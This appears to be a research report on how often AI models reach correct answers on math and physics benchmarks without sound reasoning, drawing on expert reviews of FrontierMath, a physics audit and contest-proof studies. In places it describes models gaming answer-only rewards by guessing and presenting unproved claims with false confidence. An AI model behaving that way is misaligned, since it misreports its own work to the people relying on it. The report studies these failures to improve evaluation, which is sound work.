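The mathematicians all agreed that o3-mini-high was extremely knowledgeable. It could handle problems from many areas of mathematics, and one reviewer wrote that general knowledge and understanding of the question were "not the bottlenecks here". Some problem authors had disguised the techniques their problems required, but the model was still reasonably good at finding the right theorems. Epoch concluded that it wasn't relying purely on memorization.

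The model does not seem to have recalled whole solutions, since it would then have had no need to search for the theorem behind the answer. But recognizing a disguised problem as an instance of a known theorem also depends on memory, and it can replace much of the work that the problem's author expected. The ratings are also less favorable than the comments. About 66% of the traces scored 3 or higher for bringing in relevant results, which leaves about ten that scored 1 or 2 because the model, despite its wide knowledge, didn't find the results it needed.

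According to Epoch AI, the model's biggest limitation was arguably a lack of creativity and depth. One mathematician compared it to a keen graduate student who "can name-drop many results and authors" but hasn't absorbed the material well enough to extend it or use it in a new way. Another wrote that it had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all. This reviewer found that "really sad", because a professional in combinatorics would at least have tried to look at the problem differently, even if unsuccessfully.

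A third mathematician suggested that AI would find an olympiad problem for eighth-graders harder than counting the points on certain curves over a large finite field. This could be true because the curve problem in the previous section is mostly routine for a solver who knows the Weil conjectures, while an olympiad problem may need no theory, only an idea that the solver hasn't seen before.

*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a problem that seems to fit. A grasshopper jumps on the positive integers and visits each exactly once. Can the lengths of its jumps also include every positive integer exactly once? The author gave this problem, from a Hungarian school competition, to o3-mini-high many times, and even its final answer was always wrong. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader in Hungary solved it.

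The grasshopper can do it, and the proof is short. At any point, let u be the smallest number it hasn't visited and d the smallest length it hasn't used. It jumps to a number far beyond any it has visited, then back to u. Next it jumps to a number much farther away still, then d steps to the right. If the faraway numbers are large enough, the long jumps can't repeat an earlier length. For example, a grasshopper that starts at 1 has u = 2 and d = 1, so it can go to 10, 2, 30 and 31, with jumps of 9, 8, 28 and 1. If it keeps repeating these four jumps with a new u and d each time, it eventually visits every number and uses every length.

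The example is weaker evidence for a lack of creativity than it looks. A FrontierMath contributor replied that the problem was easy and very standard, and that he had written training material on this method. If so, o3-mini-high needed only a known method and failed to use it, which is closer to the survey's low ratings for bringing in relevant results. The essay's author also used the ordinary chat version of the model, without the long reasoning of OpenAI's run.

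### How human the reasoning looked

The mathematicians also rated how closely each trace resembled human reasoning, from 1 (not human-like at all) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human mathematician). Ratings varied by mathematician and by trace. Epoch AI attributes much of this variation to the model's odd mix of abilities.

The way o3-mini-high started on a problem was among the more human parts of its reasoning. One reviewer called it a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" with "a mathematician-like sense of curiosity", and said it was good at finding quick experiments that helped it understand a problem. Mathematicians also try small cases before they attempt a proof. Another reviewer found the model's thinking slightly informal, with rough first formulations and corner cases that wouldn't be acceptable in a published paper.

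o3-mini-high's reasoning was also very wordy. One mathematician likened the model to a talkative student in an oral exam and thought this "not a bad strategy". Another found it "oddly neurotic about submitting its final answer". In one example, the model repeated in different words that it was finished and that the answer above was definitely final. Now and then it expressed doubt and recalculated some of the arithmetic behind the final formula.

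Rechecking the arithmetic can catch a slip, but it can't show that the formula is right. A model that has inferred a formula from a pattern may recheck its sums repeatedly without testing that inference, which is the step most likely to be wrong. A reader might easily mistake a lot of checking in a trace for rigour.

Epoch concedes that the repetition may not be so inhuman, because nobody can read a mathematician's full train of thought. People may be just as neurotic in private, though probably less repetitive.

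### Why the model didn't try to prove things

Epoch decided that laziness alone could not explain the model's behavior, since one reviewer had noticed that it was "not afraid to compute and write code when needed", which is tedious work. Epoch suggested that the formal reasoning mathematicians have in mind may be scarce in the text models are first trained on, and that later training brings it out only imperfectly.

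Developers of openly available reasoning models usually train them with rewards for a correct answer in the right format. Fedotov also wondered whether this produces a "sneaky" student who cares only about getting the task done, even by a random guess. He acknowledged that outsiders don't know how OpenAI trains its models. Still, the unsound solutions that Mang and colleagues examined came from a model trained with similar rewards, so his explanation is plausible for this one.

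Both explanations could be true, and the test itself may also have contributed. Once a model has settled on a conjecture, proving it doesn't raise the model's FrontierMath score, and the attempt uses up tokens. The survey therefore can't show whether o3-mini-high was unable to prove its conjecture or just didn't try. The obvious next step was to ask the model for a proof, but Epoch had only the finished traces from OpenAI's run, and the public version of the model was weaker.

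Epoch AI thought later models would probably reason less like the human mathematicians whose writing o3-mini-high had learned from, as training relied more on synthetic data, or computer-generated examples. Mathematics suits such training because a program can check the results. Epoch compared o3-mini-high with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean and learned largely, perhaps entirely, from synthetic data.

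## What have problem authors said about solutions by later models?

The mathematicians who read o3-mini-high's traces all rated the same features. Epoch doesn't seem to have repeated this with a later model. Instead, when a model solved a Tier 4 problem, Epoch sometimes asked the problem's author about the solution and published a sentence or two of the reply. The table lists these comments and two on test problems in the style of Tier 4.

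| Author of the problem | Model | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Ono (test problem) | o4-mini | May 2025 | Correct, after the model tried an easier version first |
| Jonathan Novak | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | October 2025 | Same approach as his own |
| Dan Romik (test problem) | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | October 2025 | Correct, by applying known techniques heuristically |
| Joel Hass | GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Proposed a harder version, which the model also solved |
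| Ken Ono | GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | Generally favorable, but the explanation lacked rigor |
| Dan Romik | GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Impressed |
| Jay Pantone (two problems) | GPT-5.2 Pro, after GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | January 2026 | Valid, but with numerical shortcuts he didn't intend |
| Not named | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Epoch: the model apparently used a 2011 preprint the author didn't know |
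| Bartosz Naskręcki | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | "very nice, clean, and feels almost human" |

### The Berkeley meeting

The earliest comment dates from a weekend in Berkeley when thirty mathematicians wrote the last of the Tier 4 problems. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a problem earned its author $7,500 if o4-mini couldn't solve it. Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting and consulted for Epoch, gave the model what he considered a good PhD-level open question and watched its reasoning on the screen for ten minutes. The model spent two minutes on the literature, wrote that it wanted to try a simpler "toy" version first, and then solved the full problem. Ono said he had never seen a model reason like that and that this was what a scientist does.

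A mathematician might well begin with a toy version of the problem, but a model might also do so before extending a pattern without proving it. The article doesn't report whether o4-mini justified the step from the toy version to the full problem. The model's comment on its method was "No citation necessary because the mystery number was computed by me!" Yang-Hui He, another mathematician at the meeting, joked that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation" because it was so confident about everything.

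### Solutions the authors recognized

Novak gave the clearest statement that a model solved a problem the way its author intended. Deep Think solved five Tier 4 problems, including one of his that no other developer's model had solved. He told Epoch AI that the model's approach was "identical to what I had in mind". He added that the problem belongs to a fairly large class of limits from random matrix theory that can be computed with essentially the same argument.

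The second remark makes the first less surprising. A model that knew the argument from another problem in the class would mainly have to recognize that it applied here and do the calculation. Epoch thought that Deep Think's progress on FrontierMath came mostly from this kind of work, which it said may also make up most of human mathematical reasoning. Novak was comparing approaches, so his comment doesn't establish that the model proved every step.

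Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, suggested a more challenging formulation of his problem after GPT-5.2 Pro solved the original, and that the model solved the new version too. This is a good test for memorized answers and lucky guesses, since neither would help with the new version, but a weaker test for heuristic reasoning, because an unproved pattern that holds for the first version may also hold for the second.

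Naskręcki, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, was the most enthusiastic of the authors. He had once called AI "a very advanced calculator". His own solution to his problem ran to about 13 pages, and GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts. In an X post that NDTV reproduced, Naskręcki wrote that it was eerie to see an algorithm solve a task he had curated for about 20 years, and that he now had a tool that understood his idea as well as the top experts in his field. The second remark suggests that he recognized the idea in the solution.

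The model probably had a workable approach that it rarely carried through without a mistake, which would explain its one success in 11 attempts. A lucky guess or a memorized solution seems less likely. Naskręcki told Science in Poland that the answer was supposed to be a very large number so that a model couldn't hit on it by accident, and according to the commentary site Garry's List, OpenAI didn't have his solution to train on because Epoch held out the problem. However, a delighted post on X doesn't show that anyone checked the solution line by line, and a solution can feel clean and human but leave a step unproved.

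### Numerical shortcuts

Pantone works in analytic combinatorics, which uses calculus to count things. Models solved two of his problems. He judged the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5 was the first to solve one and GPT-5.1 the first to solve the other, and GPT-5.2 Pro later solved both. Epoch AI doesn't specify which model's solutions he was describing.

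His problems are private, but one of the two public Tier 4 samples, written by Ono, shows how such a shortcut could work. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) reprints the sample and explains that Tier 4 answers had to be exact numbers of at least about 20 digits. The answer to Ono's sample has around 70 digits.

The problem starts with a list of conditions that determine two primes, which turn out to be 227 and 5. It then defines two functions, F and G, and asks what happens to

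F − G + F/G − G/F

as z approaches 227/20 from above in the complex plane. Both functions grow without bound there, but F − G approaches a finite limit. F/G and G/F therefore both approach 1 and cancel, which leaves only the limit of F − G. The final answer comes from the simplest polynomial with whole-number coefficients that has this limit as a root.

F is one of Ramanujan's mock theta functions, and Ono and two colleagues proved a formula for such limits in 2013. In this case it gives

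−4 Σ (1 + ζ)²(1 + ζ²)² ⋯ (1 + ζⁿ)² ζⁿ⁺¹, with n running from 0 to 9,

where ζ = exp(2πi · 227/20) and the product is empty when n = 0. The formula turns an infinite problem into ten terms that a computer can add exactly. A solver who states it correctly and does the rest of the algebra has a rigorous solution, even if the formula itself is recalled.

A solver who has never seen the formula could calculate F − G at points closer and closer to 227/20 and extrapolate to get many digits of the limit. Standard software can then search for a polynomial with whole-number coefficients that has a root matching those digits. With enough digits, the search should find the right polynomial, and the final answer would then be correct. A seventy-digit answer is too long to guess blindly, but a solver could get it right this way without proving that the limit exists or that the polynomial is the right one.

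Pantone's shortcuts may have been quite different. His word "valid" doesn't establish whether they came with a proven error bound, and if they didn't, the solutions were heuristic.

Romik gave Deep Think two of his own problems in the style of Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, the model connected the first to known techniques and applied them heuristically to get the correct answer. Romik thought the second required more creative leaps, and Deep Think failed it. To his amazement, the older and weaker o3-mini had once solved it. That single success may reflect luck as much as ability, and o3-mini may have found either the intended idea or a way around it.

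Three months later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Romik that no model had solved before. Epoch AI reports only that he was impressed. He had also been impressed with Deep Think, even though he found that it lacked the originality and deep reasoning of a good human mathematician, so his praise doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 Pro proved its answer.

Ono's review of GPT-5.2 is similarly hard to interpret. He was generally favorable but found the rigor of the model's "prose explanation" somewhat lacking, which could mean either that the model left out reasoning it had worked out or that its solution was heuristic. By the time the review appeared, Ono had left academia for Axiom, an AI company that works on mathematics.

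### The preprint the author didn't know

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

This report counts the model as having recalled a large part of the solution, even though it may have looked up the preprint rather than remembered it. Epoch allows web searches, and the model still had to recognize that the preprint was relevant and do the remaining work. But the author presumably judged the problem's difficulty without knowing about this route, so solving it was less of an achievement than its place in Tier 4 suggests.

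The case also shows a weakness in author reviews. An author can easily tell when a model departs from the intended solution, but may not be able to tell whether the model invented the new approach or took it from a paper the author has never read. If the model doesn't cite the paper, its argument may look original. The contributor whose formula turned up in his own forgotten slides could have made this mistake about his own work.

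### A plausible assumption that fails

One author thinks models kept getting his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, according to Epoch AI. He met the same problem in his own research, where he had to attempt a proof. Models that did so might realize that the truth is more subtle.

o3-mini-high's unproved conjecture happened to be true, so it got full marks. On this author's problem, as on the curve problem, the shortcut apparently leads to a wrong answer, so a test that checks only answers can catch it. Problem writers could make heuristic reasoning much less profitable by choosing more questions where the obvious pattern eventually breaks.

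The author is guessing why the models failed, and an error in the benchmark can also make every model appear to fail. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a fault in its grader had affected the scores on one Tier 4 problem, which five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. The statement of another Tier 4 problem was wrong. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. In this case, though, the author had his own research to support the subtler answer.

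Models have since solved every problem left in Tier 4, so if this author's problem is still in the set, some model has answered it correctly. It would be useful to know whether that model tested the assumption, found the answer some other way, or benefited from a correction to the problem.

### Why the reviews don't give a rate

The reviews contain clear examples of heuristic reasoning and reliance on known work. Novak's and Naskręcki's comments are compatible with rigorous solutions, although neither wrote that the model had proved everything. No author described a pure guess, which would be unlikely to succeed if the answers have 20 digits or more.

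The verdicts can't show how often models take shortcuts, because too many solutions have none. By March 2026, models had solved 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems at least once, according to Epoch AI. At least six of the 20 had a correct solution that took a shortcut: Pantone's two, the one with the preprint, and the three that models had solved by the launch of Tier 4 using unjustified assumptions. For roughly eight others, Epoch seems to have published no comment on the reasoning. The share with a shortcut could therefore range from 30%, if none of those eight involved one, to 70%, if all of them did. This range assumes that the remaining authors would have mentioned a shortcut.

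In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved another author's problem in two separate runs, when no other model had solved it. Epoch AI posted the author's comment as an image. Two correct answers make a lucky guess unlikely, but the model could have used the same shortcut both times.

Epoch mostly published comments on problems that a model had just solved for the first time, which could bias the sample. The problems most open to shortcuts were probably solved first, so those that remained unsolved until 2026 may have been harder to solve that way. That would help explain why all three launch solutions had unjustified assumptions while several later reviews were favorable. But the models had also improved a great deal in the meantime, and the comments aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

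### After March 2026

No problem author seems to have published a review of a Tier 4 solution by any model released after March. The largest rise in scores came just after the last reviews. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 reached about 75% a few months after GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, and that Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5. The later scores are on the corrected problems, so part of the rise may come from the corrections.

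One Tier 4 problem author, He, concludes from the latest scores that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. Research problems in mathematics usually require a proof, so First Proof is better evidence for this claim than the Tier 4 scores.

Mathematicians have meanwhile had more important AI solutions to read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The results ranged from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that were wrong, according to He.

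Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting mathematicians' responses. Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his, which replaces a manifold (a smooth space of any dimension) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He was stunned to find the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Like Novak, Sauer recognized his own method in a model's work, but the solutions he read are public, so other mathematicians can check whether he is right.

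## What do expert audits of other answer-checked problems show?

The most complete count of correct answers with faulty reasoning comes from physics. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 AI solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and searched each one for false steps. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained at least one false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two.

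That is about 1%. In the FrontierMath reviews, mathematicians found shortcuts in up to six of o3-mini-high's 13 correct traces, and models took shortcuts on at least six of the first 20 Tier 4 problems they solved. The physics solutions came from newer models than most of the FrontierMath solutions did, but the difference probably has more to do with what the reviewers looked for. The mathematicians objected when a model relied on something it hadn't proved, while the physicists objected only when it wrote something false.

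### How the physics audit worked

Yeadon and colleagues, most of them physicists at Durham University, needed expert labels to test whether AI models can find errors in other models' reasoning. They started with the 228 questions on physics and neighboring subjects in Humanity's Last Exam. They discarded questions that had images, mainly tested knowledge of facts, or were multiple-choice and therefore easier to guess, which left 99. They used nine of these in a trial and later dropped 11 more because they made no physical sense or had more than one defensible answer.

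These choices removed many of the questions that a model could most easily answer by guessing or from memory. Correct answers without a sound argument are therefore probably more common across all of the exam's physics questions than in the questions that remained.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question, in numbered steps with one logical operation per step. Readers couldn't see anything a model had tried and dropped before it started writing the solution.

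For each solution, the readers decided whether the final answer was correct and which numbered step contained the first false statement. A model could try an approach and abandon it without penalty, but a false statement counted as an error even if the model made it while exploring and later corrected it.

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, because the team lacked the resources to label the rest. AI models labelled all 237 through a debate. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed labels, GPT-5.5 challenged them and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also labelled the solutions independently, and Claude gave a final verdict with all of this as input. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, so it was partly judging its own work.

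The lead author, a physicist, then combined the two sets of labels and, with some help from other AI models, settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. This one person's judgement decided the labels of 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 in the most important group, those with a correct answer and an error.

The table shows how often readers agreed. In the trial, six people independently labelled the same 18 solutions. For the main study, the table compares the physicists with the AI debate.

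| Question | Two readers in the trial | Physicists and AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Which step is the first false one? | 0.434 | 0.514 |

Readers who agree that a solution contains an error often disagree about where it is, partly because two neighboring steps can both be reasonable choices. If choices one step apart count as agreement, the trial's agreement figure rises from 0.434 to 0.643.

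The middle row matters more for this report's question. The physicists and the AI debate both labelled the same set of solutions, and for roughly a fifth of them (about 36) they disagreed about whether there was an error. Some of those 36 had wrong answers, but the number is still large compared with the 24 solutions that had correct answers and were ultimately judged to contain an error. A different adjudicator might have arrived at a noticeably different count than 24.

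### Errors that didn't change the answer

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution. Eight either occurred while the model was exploring an approach or were repaired before its conclusion. For example, one question asked for the largest possible Choi rank of a certain quantum channel. A quantum channel is a process acting on a quantum system, and its Choi rank is roughly the number of separate operations needed to describe it. The model claimed that the rank was 1 in a special case, but several steps later it calculated that the rank in that case was d, the dimension of the system, and went on to the correct result.

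Seven errors were in side remarks. For example, one question asked for the amplitude of a wave after it passes through a slab of material whose properties change over time. The model got the amplitude right but misdescribed the wave's phase, which the question hadn't asked about.

Another seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that left the answer unchanged. In one solution, the model's formulas for two sums contained the same wrong factor, a Jacobi symbol. This quantity from number theory could only be 1 or −1 here, so when the model multiplied the two sums, the two copies of the factor multiplied to 1 and the error canceled out.

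This error seems luckier than the other harmless ones. If the question had asked for only one of the sums, the answer would have had the wrong sign for some values of n, such as 3. A strict reader might call an error like this load-bearing, because the written argument uses a false formula. If all seven slips counted as load-bearing, the number of correct answers with a failed argument would rise from two to nine, or about 6% of the 154.

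### The two lucky answers

One of the two failed arguments concerned equations that describe the sound of a violin. The question asked which group of quantities changes when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last quantity in the group goes up or down. The right group is μ, a₂ and f₂. The AI model justified its answer of "down" by arguing that the amplitude a₂ decreases, but the last quantity is f₂, a resonance frequency.

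The answer was still right, because a mute adds mass to the bridge, which lowers its frequency. The frequency of a simple vibrating object is proportional to √(k/m), where k is its stiffness and m is its mass, so an object that becomes 21% heavier vibrates about 9% more slowly. The team had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, but this part of the question had only two possible answers, so even an irrelevant argument had a good chance of reaching the right one.

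The other failed argument was about a theory with extra dimensions of space. In such theories, a particle comes with a series of heavier versions, and the eigenvalues of an equation determine their masses. The problem was to count the eigenvalues below 14 for particles of spin 2. The answer is three (0, about 11.79 and about 11.85).

The AI model argued from a symmetry that every eigenvalue except 0 occurs exactly twice. It also used a wrong frequency in its calculation. It counted 0 once and the next eigenvalue twice, for a total of three. The next two eigenvalues are actually different, 11.79 and 11.85, but treating them as equal did not change the count because both are well below 14. If the question had asked how many eigenvalues lie below 11.82, the correct answer would have been two. The model's argument could not have given that answer, because 0 plus any number of identical pairs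 is an odd count.

Both solutions fit the label "guessed" because their only argument for at least part of the answer is invalid, although neither answer was a blind guess. The answers, a direction and a small whole number, are also easy to get right by luck. Epoch AI's guessproof rule would probably have excluded both questions from FrontierMath.

### Why "no false step" doesn't mean "rigorous"

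The other 130 correct solutions look reassuring, but the physicists' rules let missing proofs and plausible unsupported claims pass.

For example, a model that guesses the stack-sorting formula from four small cases writes nothing false, so a reader who followed these rules would find no error. The same is true of a model that has memorized an answer and writes a plausible derivation around it. Humanity's Last Exam is openly available, so some of its questions may have been in the models' training data.

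The audit therefore shows that at least two of the 154 answers were guessed, and it gives no figure for heuristic or recalled ones. Some of the 130 are no doubt rigorous, but the labels can't show how many.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on training models to reason soundly as well as answer correctly, defines an error much more strictly. It instructs an AI judge to count random guessing and skipped steps as flaws. A single unsupported step is enough to fail a solution, even if its answer is correct. Physicists applying this rule would probably have passed far fewer than 130 solutions.

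The audit is also about physics, where people often accept an approximation or a numerical result that a mathematician would want to see proved. Its figures therefore can't be used for the exam's mathematics questions, and no comparable audit of those seems to have appeared. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checks the exam's own questions, answers and reference solutions, not the reasoning of models. Its list of errors in reference solutions would still suit an audit of models quite well. It includes rules applied where they don't hold and reasoning that looks correct but contains a subtle mistake.

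### Contest answers with and without a proof

The nearest equivalent in mathematics is a study of easier problems, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges graded 5,062 AI solutions to contest problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

Part of the corpus is 112 problems from four 2025 contests for American high-school students, including the AIME, a qualifying round for the national olympiad. These contests normally check only the final answer. The researchers kept only solutions that ended in the correct answer, rerunning a model if necessary, and judges decided yes or no on whether each one contained a valid proof. Auditors ask the same question about FrontierMath.

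Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 found the correct answer about equally often. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. The paper reports that 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, but doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all its answers or only the correct ones. Either way, roughly 30% to 40% of o3's correct answers lacked a valid proof.

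Many of these answers may still have had a sound idea behind them, because the judges were strict about gaps. They forgave small slips, but they failed a solution that extended a pattern without proof, left out long calculations or called a difficult step trivial. They had to assume that a model couldn't derive any step it skipped. So o3's failures include false arguments, heuristic ones and probably some proofs that the model could have completed but didn't. However, the models had clear instructions to write a full proof and to admit any step they couldn't justify. FrontierMath's prompt doesn't ask for a proof, so correct answers there may come with even less argument.

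The judges often saw heuristic reasoning elsewhere in the corpus. One geometry problem required a proof that three points always lie on the inscribed circle of an acute triangle. Grok 3 Mini considered the equilateral case and some numerical examples, such as the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 2). When the numbers didn't quite match, it attributed the mismatch to rounding errors and concluded, correctly but without proof, that the statement was always true.

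In more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004, often for problems unrelated to geometry, and always where it seemed to be stuck. A reader who didn't look up the citation could have mistaken it for a known theorem.

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those solutions. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong about 5% of the time. That error rate is too low to explain the difference between o3 and Gemini.

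Invalid proofs were more common on the harder contest problems. This might mean they are even more common when models answer research-level questions correctly, but the study tested models from the first half of 2025, and newer models are much better.

### How the gap closed on school contests

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich, shows how quickly models improved. It tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place, before the problems can enter training data. Some contests check only answers, while others require proofs, for which graders can give partial credit. The table combines results from Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, and Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*. The proof contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad in the 2025 rows and the USA Mathematical Olympiad in the 2026 rows.

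| Year | Model | Answer-only problems | Proof contest (share of points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 91.3% | 38% |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 90.4% | 12% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 32% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Unlike the Open Proof Corpus, these figures don't show how many correct answers lacked a proof, because the two columns cover different problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder than the answer-only contests of 2025, which explains much of GPT-5's drop from 91% to 38%. In 2026, the answer-only problems included some the researchers chose because earlier models had failed them, which helps explain why GPT-5.5 did better on proofs than on answers.

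The ranking of the models is more informative. In 2025, Grok 4 scored almost the same as GPT-5 on answers but earned less than a third as many points for proofs. Many of its first attempts at the olympiad problems gave only a final answer.

Selection raised even the 2025 proof scores. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked its best one through a knockout tournament. A judge who looked at some of the unselected solutions estimated that the scores would have been below 10% without this step.

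A year later, the best models had closed the gap between answers and proofs on school contests. No model released before the 2025 USA olympiad scored 5% or more on it, but GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 edition. AI judges graded the 2026 solutions first, and the researchers then reviewed every one. Good answers still did not guarantee good proofs, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on proofs than on answers.

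### Answers and proofs at research level

A model that writes excellent contest proofs can still struggle with research problems. *IMProofBench*, by Schmitt and colleagues, tests both answers and proofs on 77 research-level problems, which range from oral-exam questions for graduate courses to open questions from the contributors' own work. Each problem's main question asks for a proof, which the problem's author grades from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it. Many problems also have follow-up questions with definite answers, which a program checks. The models can use mathematical software and search the web.

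GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did best. It scored 75% on the follow-up questions and produced a complete proof for an estimated 49% of the main ones. The same model earned 95% of the points at the USA olympiad.

The 26-percentage-point difference between the answer and proof scores is approximate. The answer score covers 40 problems and the proof score covers 62. The authors had graded 39 of GPT-5.4's proofs, and a statistical model estimated the missing grades from each AI model's ability and each problem's difficulty. A bug also cut short five of the 39 graded attempts, which may have lowered the proof score slightly.

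The follow-up questions can be much easier than the main one, so it also doesn't follow that about a third of the correct answers were lucky. For example, the benchmark's public sample problem is about stable graphs, which are networks with a whole number attached to each point, subject to certain conditions. The genus of such a graph is the sum of these numbers plus the number of independent loops. The main question asks for a formula for N(g), the number of stable graphs with genus g and exactly three edges. The follow-up questions ask for N(3), N(8) and N(10000), which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276.

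A program can find N(3) and N(8) by listing all the possibilities, without a formula. Grok 4 submitted a brief sketch whose formula still contained a long sum. A computer can evaluate that sum for any g, so the formula is enough to answer all three follow-up questions, but the sketch earned only 2 of 3 points on the main question.

GPT-5 got full marks with a method that could be mistaken for pattern matching. It first worked out from theory that the formula had to be a cubic polynomial in g whose coefficients depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6. Four values determine a cubic, so the model computed values of N(g) for each remainder and solved for the coefficients. This is sound because the theory had already ruled out every other kind of formula, much as the Weil conjectures did in the FrontierMath curve problem. The model also found that g = 2 is an exception, where the general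 formula gives 3 but N(2) is 2.

The author, who could read GPT-5's whole argument, recognized it as the intended solution. Someone who saw only the computed values and the final formula would probably have called it heuristic.

Across all the problems with both kinds of score, the correlation between answer scores and proof grades was 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A model's answers are therefore only a rough guide to the quality of its proofs, and a good answer can come with a weak proof, or the reverse.

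When a proof failed, the mistake was often hard to see. Models tended to add a single false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier, and to present it confidently, for instance as a consequence of a "well-known result". Different models sometimes made the same mistake independently, so agreement between models is weaker evidence for an answer than it seems.

Like the physicists, the mathematicians agreed more about answers than about reasoning. When several graded the same solutions to 18 problems, two graders gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time. They agreed 94% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 67% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some disagreements arose because a grader didn't know that a result the model cited existed. Such disagreements should be less common in the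 main grading, where authors mark solutions to their own problems.

GPT-6 Astra proved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, which suggests that these proof scores already reflect an older generation of models. But First Proof has no answer-checked version of its problems, so it can't show whether the gap between answers and proofs has closed at research level too.

### Answers that the model presents as guesses

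MathArena now takes questions from recent research papers and uses Lean to check proofs. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% of the September 2026 questions correctly but proved only 35.8% of the statements in a separate set for Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse on answers (82.1%) but better on proofs (47.2%). Writing proofs in Lean is a separate skill, and the two sets contain different problems, so the scores are weak evidence of how Sol found its answers.

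The newest models more often admit what they haven't proved, which is more useful to auditors. Such admissions were rare in 2025. The Open Proof Corpus contains more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of them, 109 of which o3 wrote. The models that Schmitt and colleagues tested also almost never declined to give an answer, even on open problems.

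In August 2026, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong answers to MathArena's research questions and presented all 13 as guesses. In a companion test, the researchers asked it to prove statements that they knew to be false. It didn't claim to have a proof in any of its 168 responses. In 77 it pointed out that the statement was false, and in the other 91 it said it couldn't prove the statement.

An auditor would also want to count how many of Astra's correct answers were labelled as guesses, since each would have scored full marks without a proof. Outsiders can do this because MathArena publishes the models' responses, but the count would miss any heuristic solution presented as a proof.

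## How reliable are the classifications and the reported frequencies?

Across the audits, the reported share of correct answers with a shortcut or a failed argument ranges from about 1% to nearly half. The models and problems differed, but much of the variation comes from what the reviewers counted as either.

### What the reviewers counted

The table shows which of three hypothetical solutions would count against the model in each audit. All three reach the correct answer. The first extends a pattern from four small cases, as in the stack-sorting problem. The second gives a complete proof that the problem's author hadn't thought of. The third gives the author's own proof but adds a false remark about something the question didn't ask.

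| Audit | What reviewers counted | Correct answers affected | Extended pattern | Unintended proof | False side remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of o3-mini-high | Departures from the intended reasoning | At most 6 of 13 | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Authors' comments on Tier 4 | Whatever the author chose to mention | At least 6 of 20 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Physics audit, all errors | False steps | 24 of 154 | No | No | Yes |
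| Physics audit, failed arguments | False steps that the answer depended on | 2 of 154 | No | No | No |
| Contest answers by o3 | Missing or incomplete proofs | Roughly 30% to 40% | Yes | No | Usually not |

The survey's row includes "perhaps" because Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores* describes cheesing in two ways. The text describes it as essentially guessing, but a chart caption describes it as not solving the problem as intended. A complete proof by an unexpected route is cheesing only under the caption's definition, and the mathematicians may not all have read the term the same way.

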